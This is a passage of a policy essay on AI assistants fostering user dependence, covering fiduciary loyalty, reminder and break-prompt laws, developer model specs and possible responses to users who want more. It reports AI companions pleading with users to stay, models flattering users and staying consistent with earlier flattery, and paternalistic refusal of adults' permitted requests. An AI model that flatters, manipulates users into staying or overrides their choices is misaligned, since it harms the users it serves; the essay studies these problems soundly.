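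In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to treating technology companies as fiduciaries for their users. The directors of a typical American technology company already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. If the company earns money by holding users' attention and selling advertising, loyalty to users would often mean acting against shareholders, and Khan and Pozen doubted that directors could serve both. They also feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look more trustworthy than they are and distract lawmakers from stronger remedies, such as limits on market power or on the business model.

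Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a legal duty to users would take priority over shareholders' profits. He seems to be right about the law, because shareholder-owned companies already serve as fiduciaries. Banks act as trustees, and their shareholders' interests don't excuse them from loyalty to beneficiaries. But the banks' record also supports Khan and Pozen. Langbein mentions class actions alleging that banks moved trust money into their own mutual funds without proper regard for the beneficiaries. One of these reportedly cost First Union $23 million. The duty did not prevent the conduct, but it gave the beneficiaries a way to get compensation.

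The objection is strongest for a company that depends on advertising, because loyalty might forbid its main source of income. A subscription business could be loyal to Ana and still make a profit, though it would have to give up the revenue it earns by making her reluctant to leave. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives them more freedom to put users first, but a duty of loyalty would require them to do so.

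### Who would owe the duty

Recent proposals apply loyalty directly to AI, including Lange's comparison of the developer to a trustee. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from agency law and looks at systems that carry out tasks for people. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, will work well on systems that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret. In a joint project called Loyal Agents, Consumer Reports and Stanford researchers are working on agents that would act for consumers in transactions. An agent that buys Ben's office supplies could be loyal to him in every purchase and still encourage him to delegate more than he should, so a duty written around transactions would not cover a wish for more delegation that the agent helped create.

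The duty of loyalty is a poor fit for the model itself, because the remedies in trust law are to undo the transaction, hand over the gain or pay for the loss, and a model has no money and has made no gain. Loyalty can still describe how the model should behave, just as a bank's trust department has rules for its clerks while the bank pays if they break them.

That leaves the developer and the operator, the business that builds a product on a developer's model. They are sometimes the same company, as with ChatGPT. But Replika's companions once ran on an OpenAI model, and Luka, the operator, knew far more than OpenAI about its users' attachment and earned the money from it. A duty about keeping users should therefore fall mainly on operators like Luka. A duty not to train the model to flatter would fall on the developer, because an operator can reduce flattery with instructions but can't easily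 remove it.

The bank cases suggest how a model's developer and its operator might share responsibility. The banks in Etridge had not pressured the wives themselves, but a bank on notice of the risk could lose its security if it failed to take reasonable steps, such as making sure that the wife had a solicitor's advice. Lord Bingham wanted these steps to be clear, simple and workable, so that lenders could rely on ordinary loans. Similarly, an operator that knew a model tended to encourage dependence could be required to take specified steps before profiting from people who had become attached, even though it had not trained the model.

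### Every seller wants customers back

A company might reply that bakers, barbers and novelists also hope people will return, and the law doesn't call them disloyal. Langbein makes much the same point about advisers. When his dentist tells him he needs a $1,000 gold crown, the dentist will profit from fitting it. The strict trust rule would require a second dentist to do the work. Regulators don't demand this, because the extra visits would cost patients more in total than the crowns recommended dishonestly that they prevented.

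The law allows the dentist's conflict of interest, but if he abuses it, he can lose his licence and patients can sue him. In 1992, undercover investigations in California and New Jersey found evidence that Sears Auto Centers were selling customers repairs they didn't need. Sears took a $27 million charge to settle the claims, and its reputation suffered badly. Doctors who charge by the visit gain from treating too much, and doctors paid a fixed amount by a patient's insurer gain from treating too little. The US Supreme Court observed that in both systems the main check is the doctor's professional duty to the patient. Similarly, a flat fee for an assistant changes the temptation, but a duty is still needed.

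As with the baker described at the start, the comparison with shops fails once the assistant also advises people on how much to use it. If the assistant only writes Ben's emails, the company is selling him a service, and ordinary consumer law may be enough. When he asks which parts of his job he can safely stop practising, the assistant's role becomes more like the dentist's, and its answer should depend on his work, not on what the company would earn.

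The dentist example also depends on whether someone can detect the abuse. Another dentist can examine the tooth, and investigators could take a car in good condition to Sears and see what the staff recommended. Neither Ana nor a judge can examine her wish in the same way. But investigators could pose as users who say they talk to an assistant too much, ask for its advice in hundreds of conversations, and compare the answers with what they would expect from a counsellor who is paid the same whether or not the person comes back.

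## Do reminders, breaks and limits reduce unwanted dependence?

Lawmakers in California, New York and China have so far regulated mainly what a companion chatbot must display and how often, rather than what it advises. Companies have added other measures. All of these fall between giving Ana whatever she asks for and refusing her. Several are plausible, but the laws most often require a notice that the user is talking to a machine, and the case for it is mainly theoretical. The best evidence supports making an assistant less like a friend by default, which the American laws leave to the company.

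### Reminders that it is a machine

A reminder can inform people or interrupt them. Ana already knows that she is talking to a program, so only the interruption could affect her. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores defended his state's notices as interruptions. He said that people who know a companion is an AI still begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment".

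The experiments described earlier support the first half of this. Participants in the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and many still grew attached to it or came to prefer it. But the researchers did not vary how often they reminded people, so the trials don't show whether an interruption would have helped.

Mandatory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot may do nothing or even cause harm, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Laestadius is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo studies media at Michigan State University. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to expect much from reminders for people "who knowingly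 seek out a chatbot for conversation". The two also argue that reminders could make distress worse for people who are already isolated. If Ana had moved to a town where she knew nobody, a nightly reminder that she wasn't talking to a person could add to her distress.

They also worry, according to Milwaukee public radio station WUWM, that reminders of a chatbot's artificiality may encourage people to confide more in it, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer. More confiding might also strengthen reliance, since personal conversations were the ones that moved people towards AI in the 28-day study. This link from reminders to reliance is a guess, and its first step, that reminders lead people to confide more, still needs testing.

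The paper is an opinion piece, not a trial. According to MSUToday (2026), the pair urge researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, so they treat the size and even the direction of the effect as unsettled. Their warning about isolated users is a reason to run a trial that analyzes those users separately. Suppose a daily notice lowers distress by 1 point for 90 of every 100 users and raises it by 5 points for the other ten, who are the most isolated. Average distress falls by 0.4 points, and a company that published only the average could call the notice a mild success.

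Both researchers accept that a reminder can be useful in some contexts if its wording and timing are right. The clearest case is probably a user who believes a person is typing the replies.

### Break prompts and self-set limits

Friends stop talking when one of them gets tired, but a chatbot answers every message, so a break prompt supplies a stopping point. None of the chatbot trials described so far tested one. The closest evidence is the farewell hint tested by De Freitas and colleagues, which shows that a line of text at the right moment can change how long people stay. But the hint worked by arousing curiosity, and a suggestion to stop has no similar appeal.

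Timers may also measure the wrong thing. Among the young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey, session length did not distinguish those who felt dependent from the rest. Someone who opens an app 20 times a day for 10 minutes each time spends more than three hours on it and never triggers a three-hour prompt. Few of the young adults used chatbots for company, though, so long sessions might be a better warning sign for people like Ana.

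A limit that Ana sets for herself at noon still applies at eleven at night. The chatbot trials described so far offered no such limits, so the evidence comes from social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people a tool to limit their own use, and the tool substantially reduced that use.

The result may only partly carry over to chatbots. People don't much mind if a feed stops at midnight, but a chatbot that stopped then might cut Ana off in the middle of something painful, so the limit would have to let her finish. It would also work better as an app setting than as a request in the conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' simulated tests, instructed models gave way easily, and a model that Ana had told to send her to bed might do the same if she asked for ten more minutes.

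A time limit would not suit Ben, but he could tell the assistant to leave one client letter a month for him to write, or to wait for his approval before sending anything.

### A less relationship-seeking default

Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial is the strongest evidence for any of these measures because the researchers assigned warmth at random. More people shifted towards wanting the assistant while liking it less when they used the warm versions, with no measurable gain in wellbeing. A company could therefore start new users with a less warm assistant at little apparent loss to them.

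The trial did not take warmth away from anyone who was used to it, and the reaction to Replika's 2023 update suggests that removing it abruptly would hurt. Changing the default only for new users avoids that problem. People could still ask for a warmer assistant, and a request would be better evidence of what they want than their acceptance of a manner the company chose. But a plainer manner would not remove the effect of confiding in an AI, since emotional topics also increased people's wish for AI company.

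### Sending people to other people

An assistant can also encourage users to rely on friends, family or professionals. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) describes working with more than 170 mental health experts to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support offline. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI trained the model to detect when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support and to encourage contact with real people. OpenAI had made the new version ChatGPT's default on 3 October.

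OpenAI's headline figure is a 65% to 80% drop in replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. For emotional reliance alone, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the August version of GPT-5 a score of 0.507 and the October version 0.976, which would mean 493 failures in 1,000 test replies before the change and 24 after it. Outside experts found a smaller improvement when they compared GPT-5 with an older model, GPT-4o. In a review of more than 1,800 replies, GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports.

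OpenAI wrote the tests behind the 0.976, decided what counted as a good reply and graded the results. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic and that the tests are new and may change. The tests score ChatGPT's replies, not their effect on users, so a rise from 0.507 to 0.976 doesn't show that anyone rang a friend or came to depend on ChatGPT less. An assistant that sent Ana to her friends every night, which she has asked hers to stop doing, could even get full marks on a test like this.

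Long conversations are a further difficulty. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published before the October update, listed them among the situations where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. OpenAI has since reported reliability above 95% in longer conversations, again by its own measure, but Ana's relationship with her assistant has lasted for months.

Talking to people may reduce unwanted dependence more than being advised to do so. In short experiments by Shi and colleagues, people became less inclined to choose an AI after texting with a stranger for five minutes. But the researchers arranged that conversation, whereas Ana would have to call a friend herself if an assistant suggested it.

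### Hard caps and age limits

A cap ends a person's use whether or not they agree. Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours a day before it closed open-ended chat to them, and the published reactions don't show whether those teenagers were better off months later. For adults, the nearest evidence is again the social media experiment, in which people who were paid to cut down kept using it less after the payments ended, so a temporary limit may weaken a habit. But those participants had volunteered and were earning money, whereas someone who resents a cap may open a rival's app.

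A cap also applies equally to compulsive and contented users. That is easier to defend for children, whose parents limit many things they enjoy. Parental controls, which OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), let parents make some of that decision instead of the company or the state.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which regulates companion chatbots, was approved by the governor on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an operator must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and, by default, show a notice at least every three hours that reminds the user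 to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The rule for adults fits Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument fairly well, since it spares people who already know they are talking to a chatbot.

New York's law has applied to adults and children since 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice telling users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The governor's announcement presents the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use" (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*), but the statute does not require them to mention a break. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the attorney general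 can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and users have no right to sue. Under California's law, people injured by a violation can sue.

Ben falls outside New York's law. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that the law's definition of a companion excludes systems that a business uses solely for employee productivity and those that people use primarily for efficiency, research or technical help.

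China's rules go furthest. Five government bodies published the Interim Measures for AI human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes the main duties. Article 8 bars providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships, so the rules cover the assistant's conduct as well as notices. Article 10 requires warnings about overdependence. Providers must tell all users that they are talking to an AI and, whatever the user's age, prompt a break after two hours of continuous use. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and providers must build a minors' mode with time limits. Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim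 Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, which could matter for companions that plead with people who try to say goodbye.

Suppose Ana talks to her assistant from 11 p.m. to 1:30 a.m. every night, and it counts as a companion in California, New York and China. In California she would probably see no notice, because nothing has misled her. In New York she would see one at the start of each night's conversation, or about 365 a year. In China she would also get a prompt at 1 a.m. to take a break.

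| Measure | Legal duty in force | Evidence that it reduces dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is a machine | New York and China for all users; California for known minors and for adults who would be misled | A theory in favour and an opinion paper against |
| Break prompt | China after two hours; California every three hours for known minors | Untested in the chatbot trials described here |
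| Self-set limit | Not in California or New York | An experiment on social media |
| Less relationship-seeking default | Partly in China, under Article 8 | A randomised trial with chatbots |
| Referral to other people | California and New York, only for suicide or self-harm | OpenAI's tests of its own replies; an experiment with human listeners |
| Cap or age limit | China, for minors | Indirect, from paid cuts in social media use |

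The table understates the case for the crisis duties. They are meant to connect suicidal people with help, and are worth having even if they don't reduce dependence.

### Europe's proposals

The European Union has no law on AI companions in force, but in 2026 the European Commission proposed two acts that would address some of the same issues. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

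Under the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, providers of companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* The proposed age tiers are for social networks and video platforms, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, so chatbots would mainly face design rules. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A month-long randomised trial can detect some of this harm in adults, but it would be hard to justify giving children a warm companion to see whether they became dependent.

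The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would cover adults too. It would let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času* reports that the rules would also extend to chatbots that encourage repeated conversation. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, and that it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

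Article 3(3) of the draft would clarify that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). This could make it harder for a company to argue that a manipulative farewell, such as a plea to stay, has no commercial effect on someone who pays nothing for the extra minutes.

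### Who chooses the measure and who builds it

Critics of the Digital Fairness Act object that users have to find the switch that turns off addictive features. In the headline of *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), users still have to "do the work". The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt told The Brussels Times (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*) that a switch hidden in the settings puts "all the responsibility on the user". Her group wants addictive features off by default.

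Ana can choose a self-set limit or a plainer manner without anyone deciding that she has a problem. If she sets a limit and then keeps raising it, the company has better evidence that her wishes conflict than it would get from her hours of use. But the people who most need a limit may never set one. Notices and caps reach those people, along with everyone else, including isolated users whom a notice might hurt. A default is a compromise, because it applies to people who never open the settings and others can change it. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a chatbot's warmth in five steps, so a developer could let users choose a level.

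The company that benefits from use usually designs whatever measure a law requires. It chooses the wording, timing and place on the screen, and can test several versions on its users. If it tried ten break notices and kept the one after which the most people kept talking, it could comply with California's three-hour rule while defeating the rule's purpose. Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit interface design that undermines the act's digital fairness duties, but an inspector would need the company's test results to prove a violation.

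Current rules don't require operators to report those results. California will require annual reports from companion chatbot operators from 1 July 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says these reports will cover suicide-prevention procedures and the number of crisis referrals. The state could therefore know how often chatbots gave out a helpline number but not whether the notices helped anyone log off.

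## What should the assistant do when the user asks for more?

Notices and caps operate around a conversation, but the model still replies when Ana asks it to stop suggesting friends or Ben asks it to take over another part of his job. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions on how they want their models to reply, but differ on how much to leave to the model's judgement. Their rules and the arguments below mostly support doing what the user asks by default, but stopping any encouragement to ask for more. Limits make sense mainly when users set them for themselves or when the user is a child.

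### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. A user can override a "guideline", such as one about tone, with just a hint, but nobody using the model can override a "root" rule. In October 2025 the company added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if someone sees the assistant as a companion.

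The section gives its guidance largely through sample replies. When a user feels close to the assistant and asks whether that is okay, the assistant should say it is, provided the feelings don't harm their relationships or make them withdraw from what matters in life. It must not claim a special connection or promise to understand the user as others never could. When a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, the assistant should sympathise, warn that this might leave them lonelier, and ask whether they have told their friends how they feel. The assistant must not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative.

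Ana can't switch this rule off, but her request doesn't obviously break it. She wants the assistant to stop raising the subject of her friends, and it can do that without saying anything that isolates her. If she later says her friends are useless, the rule prohibits agreeing that she is better off with the assistant. The assistant also has to judge whether its silence about her friends over a winter contributes to her isolation.

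Another root rule, "No other objectives", bars the model from pursuing revenue or upselling. In the rule's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply is that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rule as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In practice, OpenAI decides which of Ana's hours are beneficial.

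For delegated work, OpenAI requires an agreed scope covering what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The assistant can't widen the scope on its own, even for the user's good, but it should ask the user when a broader one would substantially improve the results. The company also warns that asking people to confirm trivial steps may teach them to confirm everything. Ben faces this risk because he relies on reading before he approves to catch wrong figures.

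Anthropic relies more on judgement. It asks whether a person would endorse their reliance on reflection, and it also tells Claude to weigh what the user is asking for, their deeper goals, their unstated standards, their right to decide about their own life, and their long-term wellbeing. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion. Anthropic avoids rigid rules here because, if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, Claude might learn that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person. A rule that Claude suggest ringing a friend every night could have the same effect.

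OpenAI defends written rules by arguing that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. Published rules also let outsiders argue with the company's choices. Anthropic accepts that rules work better when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would create incentives for manipulation. Both conditions seem to apply when a user wants more of the assistant, because ratings from users who already like the assistant helped shape its judgement. By Anthropic's reasoning, a few firm rules would make sense, such as never pleading with a user to stay and never disparaging their friends. Claude could still use its judgement about how to talk to Ana.

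In her essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote that ChatGPT should be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". It could use everyday words such as "think" and "remember", but the company would not give it a backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, since these would invite unhealthy dependence. Jang worried that a patient, always positive listener might make it easier to withdraw from demanding human relationships. She discusses how the company should design the assistant, but says little about what the assistant should do once a user has formed a bond anyway.

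These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI writes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to about three months ahead.

### The case for honouring the wish

Adults have authority over how they spend their evenings, and they don't have to justify a badly spent one to the company that sells them the television. OpenAI reflects this by letting the assistant politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but telling it to respect the user's final decision. The best argument against deferring is that authority over your own life doesn't entitle you to someone else's help. A friend may decline a fourth late-night call in a week without denying the caller's right to make it. But the friend has her own sleep to protect. An assistant that turned Ana away would have no such need, so its refusal would rest entirely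 on a judgement about what is good for her.

Some users have few alternatives. A man whose illness keeps him at home, and who tires after ten minutes of speaking, can type slowly to an assistant at any hour, with long gaps between messages. Someone who tells him to see friends instead is comparing the assistant with company he can't have. For an accountant with dyslexia, having an assistant write letters may be closer to using glasses than to losing a skill. But people with the fewest alternatives are also the easiest to exploit, and in the survey of Character.AI users, seeking company from the app did not appear to make up for having a small social circle. The assistant should therefore be held to a higher standard with such users. This is only a weak reason to give them less of it, though, because the survey doesn't show that they would be better off without it.

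Many users also resent being treated as ill. One of Jang's readers replied that people in these relationships "aren't confused" and are "adults with agency" (*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*). *Love Regulation Is Conversion Therapy*, an angry Substack essay, attacks a $100,000 OpenAI grant to two researchers at the University of Missouri–St. Louis who are testing ways to increase or decrease people's love for AI companions. About 300 people are to take part, and the researchers will record the brain activity of 25 of them. The essay compares the research to attempts to change people's sexual orientation, and argues that the recordings will only confirm that the love is real.

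The comparison is overdrawn. The study looks at strengthening love as well as weakening it, and some people with an unwanted attachment would be glad of help. Real love can also be bad for the person who feels it, as when someone loves a cruel partner. The essay makes a stronger argument about the study's funder, OpenAI, which it says gains from treating attachment as a problem because acknowledging the bonds would give the company duties towards the people who have them. The GPT-4o protests showed that attached users can make a model harder to retire, so a company's interest can lead it to discourage attachment as well as encourage it.

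Refusing a user is also an exercise of power. A customer turned away by one barber can go next door, but a refusal that a developer trains into a model reaches everyone who uses it, and few of them will learn why. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so a policy that turned away one in a thousand would affect more than a million people a week. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought were good for society, it would be ruling on morality very broadly. One objection is that compliance isn't neutral either, since the company also chose the manner that made Ana want more. But a user who gets what she asked for can still decide to stop, and a refusal would take that decision away from her.

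### The case for holding back

The assistant's maker has a stake in how much Ana uses it, so she has reason to discount a "yes" when she asks whether she should talk to it more. She has the same reason to doubt the company's judgement that she has had enough. A company that charges a flat fee saves money when a heavy user writes less, so it could cut her off and claim to be protecting her health. Ana is the obvious person to decide instead. The company's stake therefore counts more against the assistant encouraging her to talk more than against it agreeing when she asks to.

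The assistant also helped to form the wish, and Ana may reflect on it with the assistant, so neither the wish nor her approval of it proves that more is good for her. The best reply is that wrongly influencing a wish doesn't give anyone the authority to overrule it. If a man has talked his brother into betting on horses, he should stop proposing trips to the races and admit what he did. He may refuse to lend his brother money for bets, but he may not take his brother's wallet. Even where the law on undue influence shifts the burden of proof, it shifts it to the company and gives the company no power over the user.

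The remaining argument is that Ana may look back in spring and wish that something had stopped her. But the assistant can't know now what she will think, and she might instead be grateful for the only thing that got her through the winter. The argument from later regret is strongest when the user has already said what they want for their future. Anthropic allows for this when it says that reliance is different if a person has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities. If Ben says in January that he wants to pass a professional examination in June, the assistant has a reason to hand some of the work back to him. It could ask Ana once whether she would like to be reminded of anything in a few months, and then do as she says.

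### When the detector is usually wrong

Some critics think companies should identify users in trouble and treat them differently. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality*, a response to Jang, argues that companies should ideally already have systems for detecting dependency. Like the addiction questionnaires, such systems would mostly flag people who don't have the problem when the problem is rare.

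Suppose 30 of every 1,000 users are dependent. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 24 dependent users and about 49 others. About two-thirds of the 73 people it flags would not be dependent, and it would miss six people who are.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose, using invented units only for comparison, that a gentle question about how things are going does a dependent user 5 units of good and does someone wrongly flagged 1 unit of harm, through annoyance. A nightly limit might do the dependent user 30 units of good and the wrongly flagged user 20 units of harm.

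| Response to a flag | 24 dependent users | 49 misjudged users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | +120 | −49 | +71 |
| Nightly limit | +720 | −980 | −260 |

The limit does more harm than good overall, although it helps each dependent user more than it hurts each misjudged one. With this detector, a response is worthwhile only if it helps a dependent user at least twice as much as it hurts a misjudged one. A gentle question can easily meet that standard. A limit, a refusal or a colder manner would need much better evidence, either that it works or that the person is dependent.

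The assumption that 3% of users are dependent may be too high. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. If the same detector looked for a group that small, about 1 flag in 43 would be correct. If 30 of 1,000 users were dependent, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make about 24 of 34 flags correct. But lowering the false alarm rate usually means catching fewer of the dependent users as well.

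A detector that relies on long hours, late nights and few mentions of friends would also wrongly flag the man who is ill at home far more often than a contented user with a busy social life. Intrusive responses would then take the most away from people who have few alternatives.

A developer can reduce the problem by checking with the person before doing anything with a serious downside. Ana knows whether she has slept, and it is easy to ask her. Her answer doesn't settle the matter, because a dependent user may deny that anything is wrong, but it gives the developer evidence that isn't in a record of her hours.

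### Four policies

The assistant could respond to Ana and Ben in four main ways. It could simply comply. It could comply and tell them that its maker gains from their use. It could stop encouraging them to want more while continuing to serve them. Or it could limit what they get.

| Policy | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Drops the suggestions and carries on as before | Takes on whatever he hands over and keeps offering more |
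| Comply and disclose the stake | Does the same, but tells her once that the company gains if she stays | Does the same, but tells him if the company earns more when he delegates more |
| Stop encouraging but keep serving | Drops the suggestions, talks when she wants to, and lets her leave without a hook | Does the work he asks for, marks the figures to check, and doesn't press for more |
| Limit | Ends the talk after a set time or refuses to drop the suggestions | Refuses to draft some letters |

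If the assistant simply complies, it respects both requests but leaves the encouragement in place. Ana's assistant could stop mentioning her friends and still end each night with a question designed to bring her back. She asked it to stop the suggestions, but she didn't ask it to make leaving harder.

Disclosure works better for Ben, for the same reasons that his consent is easier to get right. Ana already knows that companies want to keep their customers, and hearing it from an assistant she trusts may even make her trust the assistant more. Disclosure is still worthwhile when she asks for advice about the talks themselves, because the assistant's stake matters most then. In the upgrading example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant tells the user that the free plan may be enough but doesn't mention that OpenAI would gain from a sale. Good advice matters more than disclosure, but a user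 can't easily tell good advice from bad, so she would benefit from both.

The third policy removes what the company did to strengthen the wish for more and lets the user decide what to do about the wish. The company doesn't need to identify dependent users, because others lose little when the assistant stops pleading, flattering or hinting at a secret when they say goodbye. OpenAI made a small change like this for everyone in March 2026, when it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" (*Model Release Notes*). These phrases resemble the farewell hints that kept people chatting in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

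This policy is harder to apply in an existing relationship. Anthropic tested its late-2025 models by having them continue older conversations in which an earlier Claude may have flattered the user. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic did not select specifically for ones that had gone wrong, but it concluded that all three models had considerable room to improve. It attributed Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, though it found that this pushback could feel excessive to users. An assistant that remembers months of Ana's confidences is in a similar position, so a developer that wants it to stop flattering her has to train and test for that case.

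With Ben, it is harder to separate encouraging more use from helping him. If the assistant never offers anything, he won't know that it can reconcile invoices, which he might well want. It is reasonable for the assistant to mention an ability once, when it bears on the task, and not to repeat the offer if he ignores it. Marking the figures he needs to check also matters more for him than reminding him that he is relying on the assistant.

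The main objection to the third policy is that it may come too late for someone who is already dependent. An assistant can stop encouraging Ana and still be available every night, and emotional conversations seem to strengthen the wish for AI company even without special warmth. The assistant should therefore ask about lost sleep or missed work when she mentions them. Her request that it stop suggesting friends doesn't extend to ignoring her health. If she says she wants to cut down, it should help her, even though she may ask for another hour in her next message.

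A limit that the company imposes on a competent adult is the hardest of the four to defend, because the detector is usually wrong, the evidence of harm from ordinary use is thin, and the company isn't a neutral judge. A limit on the assistant's actions is easier to defend. Requiring Ben's approval before the assistant files a tax return doesn't override any wish of his, since he never asked it to act without him. Limits that users choose for themselves also avoid having the company judge who has had enough.

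### Children and people in crisis

The answer is different for teenagers because someone other than the company can decide. Parents have authority over a child's evenings that no company has over Ana's, and their income doesn't depend on what they decide. OpenAI's August 2026 version of ChatGPT for teenagers lets parents with linked accounts set quiet hours. It also adds break reminders and cues that ChatGPT is an AI, although there is little evidence that such reminders work. OpenAI reasons that teenagers have "different developmental needs than adults" (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). The assistant is not supposed to call itself a teenager's friend or use romantic language, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

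The teenage version applies to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 and to anyone whom OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates to be under 18, so some adults will get a more restrained assistant by mistake. If Ana were one of them, she would lose the manner she values and would need a quick way to correct the error. Anthropic requires users of its consumer service to be over 18. When someone says that they are younger, its classifiers flag the account for review, and the company disables it only after confirming that it belongs to a minor. Closing an account is so intrusive that the extra check is worth the delay.

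Missing someone in a crisis is so harmful that a detector should flag people on weak evidence, provided that the response is mild. Anthropic runs a classifier that detects possible signs of suicidal thinking, including in fiction, and shows a banner with helplines and other sources of human support. A novelist who sees the banner by mistake loses a few seconds. The assistant's replies still matter, and they are harder to get right over a longer exchange. In Anthropic's tests with simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk but in 86% of longer scenarios, which covered a wider range of situations.

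A crisis also makes a limit on conversation more dangerous. If Ana wrote at one in the morning that she did not want to wake up, a two-hour cap would end the conversation just when she needed someone to answer. Her earlier request about friends applied to ordinary evenings, so it should not stop the assistant from urging her to call a helpline or wake someone she trusts.
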